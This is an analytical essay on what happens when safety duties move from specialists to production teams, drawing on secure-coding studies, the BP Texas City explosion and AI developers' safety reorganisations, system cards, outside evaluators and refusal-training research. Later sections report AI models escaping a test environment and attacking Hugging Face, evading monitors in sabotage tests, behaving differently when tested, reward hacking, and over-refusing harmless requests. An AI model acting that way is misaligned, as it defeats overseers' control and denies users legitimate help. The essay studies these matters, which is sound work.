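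At the German researchers' site, a skilled and persuasive instructor spent three days teaching the team how to attack software. He seldom joined their discussions of how to solve the problems or what to do differently afterwards, and nobody took over his role when he left. The team that improved had expertise available every day, in the code that people were already working on. *Measuring secure coding practice and culture* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2023), which reviews this literature, notes that this team also had support from senior managers, who had set security as a goal.

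Palombo and colleagues likewise recommend that security experts work side by side with developers. In their study, the two embedded researchers added security checks that caused no extra trouble for the rest of the team, who then adopted them. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the team may have adopted the checks because they caused so little friction. If so, the developers may have accepted them without caring much more about security, and might have dropped a check that delayed a release. In both ethnographies, the company had gained a researcher interested in security, so part of what the researchers observed may have depended on their presence.

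Teams may not need a permanent security expert. At three software organisations, six hours of facilitated workshops over three months improved how teams approached security, even where no security experts were involved, and interviews a year later suggested that the improvement had lasted. The workshops aimed to increase developers' motivation as well as their knowledge of techniques. The evidence is again largely what participants said, but it counts against the idea that developers can only learn to process tickets.

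Formal procedures can also work. Ryan and colleagues describe a study by Lopez and colleagues of a large company whose developers, mostly not security experts, accepted its security procedures, tried in good faith to follow them and produced "mostly secure" software. Morales and colleagues studied a well-funded project that had also adopted suitable practices on paper, but its software had poor security assurance. The project had inadequate test resources, hostile relations with subcontractors and too weak a definition of finished work. A list of the practices in use would have made these two organisations look much more alike than they were.

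These cases support DORA's advice to embed security work without losing the specialists. The successful teams differed in many ways, so it is unclear how much expertise, management support or motivation each contributed to their success. The workshops suggest that expertise matters less if the other two are present. A long-running study by Tøndel and colleagues, which Ryan and colleagues also discuss, found that developers' security work was often invisible to others and so did little to spread good habits. A developer who explains to a colleague why she rejected a design makes that work visible without having to quantify it.

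### What companies let researchers see

The fieldwork covers very few companies, and most of the observational studies looked at a single firm. Ethnography is good at showing why a developer didn't fix a flaw, but it cannot show how many developers do the same. None of these researchers watched a specialist team hand its duty to a production team and compared the work before and after. They mostly saw teams that had never had much security expertise, or that were acquiring some.

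Much of the evidence is also self-reported. At the software vendor, only 15 of the 37 team members answered the first questionnaire and 12 answered the second, and those with no interest in security were presumably less likely to reply. Developers' reports may not match their code. Ryan and colleagues describe a study in which Weir and colleagues surveyed 335 Android developers and then scanned an app from each. Apps whose developers claimed to use security techniques were no more secure than the others, although Weir and colleagues thought faults in the scanning tools might have distorted the result.

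Finally, researchers can study only the companies that let them in. Ryan and colleagues point out that workplaces hostile to security are hard to study, and that training programmes need the company's agreement, so management always supports them to some degree. The vendor in the German study had just paid for a two-month penetration test, so it was probably more interested in security than many of its competitors. Companies that made developers responsible for security mainly to save money have little reason to invite an observer, and conditions there may well be worse.

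## What accident investigations found after safety was decentralised

After a fatal accident, a company may have to open its files to investigators, even if it would never open them to researchers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, interviewed 370 people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents about an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), gives an unusually full account of what happened after BP reorganised its safety work.

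### How BP reorganised process safety

Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999. Amoco had a large central staff for health, safety and the environment, including a process safety group that wrote detailed standards and reported to the senior vice president in charge of the oil business. After the merger, BP dismantled this structure and delegated most of the work to its business units, each run by a leader who also answered for its commercial results. Voluntary committees, in which refineries informally shared good practice, replaced the central group. BP saved money, but process safety staff no longer reported to senior refining executives.

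The Texas City refinery was usually its own business unit, so its managers were in roughly the position of a production team that has taken on safety duties. But the transfer was incomplete, because the refinery kept a process safety manager and four coordinators, who led its hazard studies and oversaw safety reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year. Between 2001 and 2004, this group belonged to a department that served several neighbouring plants, and it did not report directly to the refinery's leader.

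### An injury rate and a rising number of leaks

The refinery's bonus plan weighted cost measures at 50 percent and safety at 10 percent. For 2003 and 2004, the safety part depended only on the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. Managers' individual contracts also covered deaths, days away from work and vehicle accidents, but included no measure of process safety.

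BP's version of the injury rate counted a death the same as an injury. At a site with 1,800 full-time workers, three deaths or three broken wrists would raise the rate by the same amount, about 0.17. The rate is also a poor measure of the condition of pipes and valves, because a plant can run for years with decaying equipment before anyone gets hurt.

In July 2004, Texas City's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. That March, a ruptured furnace pipe had caused a $30 million fire, and in May a contractor had fallen to his death inside a tower. The managers planned to improve safety by enforcing work rules more strictly, but their plan included nothing on process safety. In August, the site's process safety manager told them that Texas City accounted for more than 90 percent of the year's process safety losses at BP's refineries. In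 September, hot water and steam killed two more workers.

Loss-of-containment incidents, in which a substance escapes from its equipment, rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board took these figures from the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, which BP had set up at the Board's urging. The totals depend on what counts as an incident. An internal BP study counted just over 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000–2001, so the later figures presumably include many smaller leaks or other substances.

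Better reporting could also have raised the number of recorded leaks, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. The share of time equipment was available to run fell over the same period, and by 2004 Texas City ranked 79th of 82 American refineries on this measure. The site's 2005 safety plan warned that people were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. If they were also hiding injuries, the "best ever" injury rate was too low.

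BP counted leaks as well as injuries. Its process safety group also tracked equipment inspections and relief valve tests, but these figures did not affect anyone's bonus, so the company had a better measure available and still managed by a worse one.

### What managers believed

In late 2004, the refinery's leader commissioned a consultancy, the Telos Group, to study its safety culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They concluded that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because it "counted" for or against them during their time in charge, while the consequences of putting off work on equipment might come under a later manager. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophic accidents. Staff reported 48,000 safety observations in 2004 under an expanded programme on safe behaviour, but the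 programme rarely covered process safety. This is good evidence that effort had moved towards the work managers were judged on.

There is also some evidence of surrogation. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates were improving. According to a statement quoted by CBS News, the Baker Panel similarly concluded that BP as a whole had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

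However, many people at BP understood the difference between injury rates and the risk of a major accident. In 2004, three of its senior process safety engineers, including the manager at Texas City, published an article warning that figures such as days away from work are a poor guide to that risk. The refinery's leader accepted the Telos findings and called them "brutal facts". Yet on 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, he told supervisors in a summary that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever". The injury rate seems to have reassured executives in London more than people who worked near the equipment.

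Relying on injury rates may also have weakened outside scrutiny. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this had reduced OSHA's attention to rarer and more destructive accidents. An inspector who relies on the same measure as the company is likely to miss the same hazards.

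### The checks before the explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a unit that made ingredients for high-octane petrol, after a month of maintenance. The startup procedure listed safety checks, and somebody had to initial each one:

- A supervisor signed that all the control valves worked, although operators had told him that one did not.
- Technicians had begun testing the alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. He then initialled the tests as complete.
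- A trainee, on his supervisor's orders, initialled the steps confirming that there were enough staff and that any unsafe conditions had been corrected.

Managers had also certified every year that the procedure was up to date, although it no longer matched how people ran the unit. Staff could close a repair job in the maintenance software without repairing anything. All this fits the definition of checkbox compliance.

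That morning, operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while almost none flowed out. At 1:04 p.m. the gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid, but the real level was 158 feet. A second alarm, meant to warn of a high level, had failed. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air and shot out of the top of the stack. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15 contractors in and around work trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

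A proper test of the alarms might have revealed that the tower's second alarm was not working. It probably would not have revealed the fault in the drum's alarm, because technicians normally tested that kind of alarm by pushing its float with a rod, which hid the damage. People can therefore carry out a check in good faith and still miss a fault.

The false signatures are harder to connect to the bonus plan. In 15 of 19 startups since 2000, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge, although the procedure told them to stop at half. They did this because too little liquid could damage a furnace. Nobody investigated the problem or corrected the instructions. Staff who have learned that a procedure doesn't fit the job may sign it without much thought, whatever their bonuses depend on. In a summary issued with the report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) linked the false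 signatures to production pressure, not to the injury rate.

The site also had a more rigorous review for restarting units after maintenance. It required a technical team to verify the equipment and senior managers to confirm that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area. Nobody carried it out this time, because the process safety coordinator for that part of the refinery did not know it applied. The coordinator was one of the remaining specialists, so keeping some specialists on site was not enough to ensure the review was done.

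### What happened when BP stopped rewarding a measure

Hazard studies, audits and accident inquiries at the refinery produced action items, which were repairs or changes to be completed. The target was to close 90 percent of the process safety items. The refinery closed 95 percent in 2002 but only 79 percent in 2004. According to the process safety manager, the rate had fallen since 2003, when BP removed it from its bonus formula.

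Out of every 100 items, 21 now remained open, up from 5. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts such an increase, since BP still rewarded cost savings and low injury rates. A company that drops a poor proxy without giving people another reason to do the work can therefore make matters worse.

The only evidence that the bonus caused the fall is the manager's remark, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board repeated but did not test. Managers were also under pressure to cut spending in 2003, and the accidents of 2004 presumably produced more items to close. Some of the fall could reflect more honest reporting, if people had been closing items without finishing the work while their bonuses depended on it.

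Audits by BP staff from other sites provide a rough check. They found 15 percent of open recommendations from hazard studies overdue in 2001, and 20 percent of open action items overdue in 2004. These figures cover different sets of items, but they make it somewhat more likely that follow-up had really worsened.

A high closure rate did not mean the refinery was safe. In 2002, the year it closed 95 percent of its items, a new director found the equipment "in complete decline". The rate gives every item the same weight, so it hardly changes when staff leave one vital item open. One item, listed after two serious incidents in 1994, was to review whether the system that included the drum was adequate. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, nobody ever completed the review, and in 2005 the drum overflowed.

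BP made the closure rate one of the site's goals again in early 2005. The measure had probably led to some useful follow-up, but the refinery also needed someone to decide which items were urgent.

### Budget cuts, turnover and old equipment

The Texas City refinery's decline began while Amoco's central safety group still existed. A review that BP commissioned in 2002 found that maintenance spending had fallen by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by another 25 percent, and Texas City nearly did. The central training staff shrank from 28 people to eight. The area went from two control-board operators to one, and in 2003 managers gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. By the day of the explosion, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

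In late 2004, BP asked for a further 25 percent cut for 2005. The refinery's leader objected and recovered less than half of it.

At Texas City, injury rates improved while the equipment deteriorated, which looks more like metric displacement than simple underfunding. But cost was also a measured target, with five times the weight of safety in the bonus plan, so the effects of the budget cuts and the incentives are hard to separate. The company's leadership ordered the 25 percent cut, and managers at Texas City would probably have made most of it without any bonus.

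The effects of manager turnover are similarly hard to separate from those of the incentives. The refinery had nine plant managers from 1997 onwards, five of them between 2001 and 2003. A manager who expects to leave soon has more reason to worry about this year's injury rate than about a pipe that may fail in five years. But frequent turnover also disrupts maintenance plans and drains knowledge from the plant, even if nobody's pay depends on a metric.

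The age of the equipment is the strongest argument against blaming decentralisation alone. The drum and its open stack had a 1950s design. OSHA cited a similar drum as unsafe in 1992 but later withdrew the citation. In 1997, Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own standards called for something safer. It did not connect them to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. Both companies left the dangerous design in place, although Amoco had a central process safety group and BP did not.

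BP's other refineries also complicate the explanation. *Baker Panel Report Blasts BP* (2007) quotes the panel's findings that all five US refineries had significant problems, but that some were far more effective at process safety than others. One refinery leader considered the 25 percent cut of 1999 unsafe and refused to make it in full. Local managers evidently had some room to protect process safety within the same company structure.

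BP had similar problems earlier at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, which had three serious incidents in 2000. The British safety regulator found that decentralised management had hindered a consistent strategy for preventing major accidents. BP's engineers blamed an excessive focus on short-term costs, reinforced by the performance measures in managers' contracts. Finding the same weaknesses at a second refinery makes the proposed mechanism more credible, although investigators examined both refineries because of serious incidents.

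### The space shuttle comparison

NASA's space shuttle programme looks like a similar case. The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. In the 1990s, NASA had come to regard the shuttle as a mature system, handed its operations to a contractor and reduced its own safety oversight. John Logsdon, a member of the board that investigated the accident, called this a mistake, according to the journalist Graham Warwick.

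NASA had also reduced its quality assurance programme, which included government inspection points, where a contractor must wait for an official to inspect the work. The places that need inspection change as an aircraft ages, but the investigators found that NASA had not adapted its inspections to the ageing shuttles. An inspector could therefore have completed every check on the list without looking at the parts most likely to have worn out. The security standards that Stevens and colleagues audited had a similar weakness.

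The link to the accident is weak, though. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) has a separate chapter on problems "not directly related to the cause" of the accident, and the outdated inspections probably belong with those. The investigators also gave other explanations, including a 40 percent cut to the shuttle's budget and workforce in the 1990s. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003) lists politics, schedule pressure and managerial complacency among the causes.

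These criticisms concern reduced oversight and an outdated list of checks. They do not show that a performance measure replaced safety, as the injury rate did for some BP executives. The Columbia accident is therefore better evidence that an organisation can lose the ability to judge a contractor's work than it is evidence that metric displacement follows a transfer of safety duties.

### How often the same arrangement ends well

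Investigators can often establish how a particular failure happened. At Texas City, they could compare a signed checklist with what the technicians had tested, and a report of a record-low injury rate with the leaks in the same years. They also had documents showing what managers knew before the explosion, which matters because memories change after a disaster. Few of the studies of software companies had evidence this detailed.

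Accident investigators study only the places where accidents happened, so their findings can't show how often the same arrangement works. Suppose 100 refineries base their safety bonuses on injury rates, another 100 use better measures, and two refineries in each group explode within ten years. Investigators will find a misleading injury rate at both wrecked refineries in the first group. They may well blame it, even though explosions were just as common in the second group.

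The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised BP for not formally reviewing how its reorganisations and budget cuts would affect safety. It also cited an American survey in which only 44 percent of chemical processing companies covered organisational changes in their safety reviews. BP's omission was therefore common, and most companies that shared it presumably did not have a similar explosion. The omission may still have raised the risk, but the investigation cannot measure by how much.

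Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone" within 12 to 18 months. Safety managers elsewhere may have written similar warnings that nobody remembers because no one died.

Comparing leaks and overdue repairs, recorded in the same way at refineries with different bonus plans and safety organisations, would be better than counting the companies that had no accident. Explosions are so rare that a badly run refinery may avoid one for decades. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that time without a process accident does not prove that all is well and can make people complacent.

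## The public record on who runs alignment work and how it is measured

Investigators at Texas City could read the refinery's bonus plan and interview the people who worked under it. Outsiders have to rely mostly on job listings, news reports and system cards to learn how an AI developer divides and rewards its safety work.

### Reorganisations at OpenAI and Google

The teams that train OpenAI's models also help decide how those models behave. OpenAI's job listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* places the Personality & Model Behavior team in post-training. The team studies how a model should treat its users and builds the results into ChatGPT. Another listing, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, describes a team that trains the company's agents, which are models that can operate a computer and carry out long tasks. That team also builds the training signal, the feedback that teaches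 a model what to do. Both are production teams, but the listings don't show whether specialists used to do any of this work.

In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". DORA makes much the same case for embedding security work. Critics replied that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately and has less leverage to delay or block a product.

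Both sides could be right, since a specialist can gain influence over a design and still find it harder to oppose a launch that her own boss wants. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, one executive now answers for both the capability and the safety of models, and developers can measure capability fairly well but safety much less easily. However, Glaese already led alignment, according to Gizmodo, and in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model the better choice is a manager who cares about the goal that is harder to measure. The July change concerned who reports to whom, and it doesn't establish that people who build the product took over any safety task.

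The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, is a more disputed case. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. This was weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI denied the report, which the Financial Times has not withdrawn. A spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes the same denial.

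Senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, but it is unclear whether those teams ship the product or work on safety. TNW assumed that they ship the product, in which case production teams have absorbed the duty. If they are safety teams, specialists still do the work within a different organisational structure, and the reporting line to Jain makes this somewhat more likely. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model over its cyber capabilities, so some part of the company could still stop work, but OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

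OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a Wired report that the teams aligning the company's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation. Such frequent changes can weaken safety work regardless of what the company measures, as manager turnover probably did at Texas City.

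Google, by contrast, is moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. People have objected both to moving safety staff closer to the model builders and to moving them further away, which suggests that an organisation chart is a poor guide to their influence.

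Much less is public about how Anthropic, Meta and xAI divide this work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November that he leads much of the company's safety work, but that doesn't show who sets the tests for a model in training.

### What the system cards count

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised it several times that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a long list of safety tests, including these:

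| Test | What it counts | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Share of difficult conversations, modelled on real use, in which the model stays within OpenAI's policies | On par with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, or better |
| Tests for users under 18 | How well the model keeps to stricter rules in six areas, such as self-harm | Better than Sol in all six |
| Fixed jailbreaks | Share of prompts designed to get round a model's refusals that it still refuses | High |
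| Adaptive jailbreaks | Whether the model withstands every one of a set number of attacks | Better than earlier models |
| Indirect prompt injection | Share of cases in which hostile instructions in a web page or file fail to redirect the model | 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
| Instruction hierarchy | Share of cases in which a user fails to override higher-priority instructions | 99.99% |
| Simulated coding work | Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in over 54,000 tasks | About half as many as Sol |

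The main figure for the Production Benchmarks is the safe completion rate. Refusals and helpful answers that the policies allow both count as safe, so a model gains nothing on this measure by refusing more than it must. But OpenAI also writes the policies and could raise the rate by loosening them. Comparisons within one card avoid this problem as long as OpenAI grades every model under the same policies.

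If a developer's staff had begun working to improve scores rather than safety, its model cards would probably contain signs of it. The company might keep relying on tests that every recent model passes, report refusal rates without over-refusal rates, test on the same kind of prompts it trained on, or drop measures on which results had worsened.

### Tests near their ceiling

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes between them. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its earlier standard tests had become relatively saturated, and it has retired two prompt-injection tests for the same reason. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra has saturated the instruction-hierarchy test. If OpenAI still uses that test as evidence of progress in later cards, outsiders will have reason to worry.

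Anthropic seems to have followed a similar course. In August 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76 percent of harmful requests, up from 97.27 percent for Claude Opus 4. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) included new, harder tests of the model's safeguards. The July card for Claude Opus 5 still reported high scores on single harmful requests, but it also covered longer conversations. Keeping an easy test can be sensible, since a sudden fall in the score would show that something had broken.

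Small changes in scores near 100 percent can also reflect large changes in the failure rate. When Astra's score on indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, its failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, about an eighteenfold reduction. At the new rate, about two in every 1,000 such attacks would still succeed.

The adaptive jailbreak test leaves more room for improvement because a model fails it if a single attack succeeds. If attacks are independent, a model that withstands 99 percent of them has only a 37 percent chance of withstanding 100 in a row. At 99.9 percent, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The test is also closer to real use, where a determined user can keep trying.

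Replacing tests makes scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI warns that readers generally should not compare scores across its cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It partly addresses this by publishing earlier models' scores in the new tables.

But such comparisons can overstate a new model's improvement. OpenAI built the fixed jailbreak set with automated attackers that tried to defeat earlier GPT models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail a random 10 percent of prompts, independently of each other. A developer collects 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that the old model failed. On those 100, the old model scores zero and the new one about 90 percent, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI notes that it expected the older models to do worse on these prompts, but it still attributes Astra's high scores to better training. The adaptive test is stronger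 evidence because its attackers adapt to whichever model they are attacking.

### Over-refusal, held-out tests and bad news

On the Production Benchmarks page, OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra scored better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Opus 5 had both a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

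The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 illustrates why both figures matter. In cyber-related tests of Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate requests more often.

OpenAI also took half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test from an attacker that had produced no training data, and the attackers in the adaptive test differed considerably from those used in training. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise familiar attacks. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training. A test that existed during training could have influenced the training, even if nobody copied its questions.

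A model may also behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, then behave differently in use. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its alignment results. It measures how often Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, discusses how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI originally included a chart comparing scores on this measure, then removed it "to reduce confusion" and added examples. It is unclear from the change log whether the chart was unflattering.

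Both companies published unfavorable findings about their own models. OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. In its card of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. At that point, at least, the company did not treat good test scores as conclusive, as a manager who had surrogated would have done.

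### What a system card leaves out

These cards contain little evidence of crude displacement, but they cannot rule it out. A system card does not set out a team's internal targets or its criteria for promotions and bonuses, and the multitask model cannot predict where effort will go without them.

Two developers could publish identical cards but reward their heads of post-training differently. One might promote its head if the safe completion rate rises and the model ships on time, while the other bases promotion partly on problems that outsiders find after release. The first head would have much more reason to neglect whatever the tests omit, but readers couldn't tell the companies apart from their cards. The cards also leave out how often the training team checked each score while adjusting the model, so readers can't judge how hard the team optimized for it.

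A lawsuit might eventually make some of this public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is only an allegation, but a court can demand internal documents like those investigators read at Texas City.

### How far the pledges on outside evaluators have gone

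Independent evaluators working inside a company could learn much of this sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge.

By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further towards keeping its pledge. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require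 narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Its other evaluators have less access, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs approval to publish.

In METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make the assessment harder to check but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. He also described the assessment as separate from the September pledge.

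Access still let METR reach a judgement that readers could not have reached from test scores alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ:

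| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
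| Transluce | Alignment tests used in post-training | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but concludes that OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over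 time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

Time may limit the assessors as much as access does. Two METR employees and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement was worse than their own. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers had acknowledged the problem themselves. Apollo's team of six will have four months.

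The arrangements also lack some of the safeguards that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. Developers still choose their evaluators, whereas the experiment assigned auditors at random. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on its requests for further access. Nobody has announced back-checks like those of the engineering colleges. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's safeguards might miss, so each one's findings may provide a rough check on the other's.

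Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Financial Express, the researchers denied wrongdoing and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had communicated with outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation and believed that company policy allowed it. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less.

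The pilot by the nonprofit Transluce is the most relevant to metric displacement because it examines whether OpenAI's post-training tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with access to selected tests and many records of earlier training runs. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, and the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

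## Training experiments with refusal as the target

Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful prompts and 900 harmless ones. Model A refuses all the harmful prompts and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Model B refuses 95 percent of the harmful prompts and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Model A has the better refusal rate on harmful prompts, but it wrongly refuses 90 harmless prompts, while Model B wrongly refuses nine. A model that refused everything would also score 100 percent on harmful prompts, with 900 wrongful refusals.

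Whether Model A is worse depends on what the harmful prompts ask for and how common they are. It prevents five harmful answers but makes 81 more wrongful refusals, or about 16 for each harmful answer prevented. Most people would accept that ratio if the harmful prompts asked for help with a biological weapon, but few would if they asked for insults. The ratio also rises when harmful prompts are rare. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, A makes about 1,800 more wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. Its score on harmful prompts is 100 percent either way, so a team that trains towards that score can't tell from it how many harmless prompts the model refuses.

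### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The examples don't mark which words made a prompt harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. The model should refuse because of the deceit, but training also links refusal to "create a video" and "can you help me", which appear in many harmless requests. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers.

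To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep everything else. For example, it changed a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one for retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. GPT-4o also wrote looser and looser paraphrases of the harmless versions. The researchers then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, a small open model. Before this training, the model refused only 3.6 percent of the harmless versions.

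After training on refusals alone, the model refused all of them. When helpful answers to ordinary requests carried 80 percent of the weight in training, it still refused 71 percent of the harmless versions but only 45 percent of the loosest paraphrases. This drop is better evidence for the mechanism than the 100 percent refusal rate, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. In a related test on Llama 2, the ordinary questions that the model refused were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the questions it answered.

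Xue and colleagues next varied the harmless examples mixed in with the refusals. They gave one version of the model about 22,000 general requests with helpful answers, and another version 248 examples they had made from the triggers.

| Harmless examples in training | Refuses maths problems | Refuses ordinary requests | Refuses harmless prompts that look harmful | Fails to refuse harmful prompts |
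|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 5% | 17% | 86% |
| About 22,000 general requests | 96% | 57% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 248 made from triggers | 1% | 21% | 59% | 8% |

A team that looked only at the last column would choose the model that refuses 96 percent of grade-school maths problems. The same trade-off appeared on a smaller scale when the researchers made the 248 examples less similar to the triggers. Failures on harmful prompts fell from 8 to 3.5 percent, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21 to 55 percent.

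Examples close to the triggers clearly helped, but less than Xue and colleagues claim. They write that their method brought wrongful refusals below the starting level, but their figures for this model are above that level on all five harmless tests.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of examples. With the general requests mixed in, the model refused 98 percent of the harmless prompts that look harmful but none of the maths problems. Whether the model refused maths problems therefore depended on the training method, but it refused lookalikes with both methods. All the models were small, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the percentages don't carry over to commercial models.

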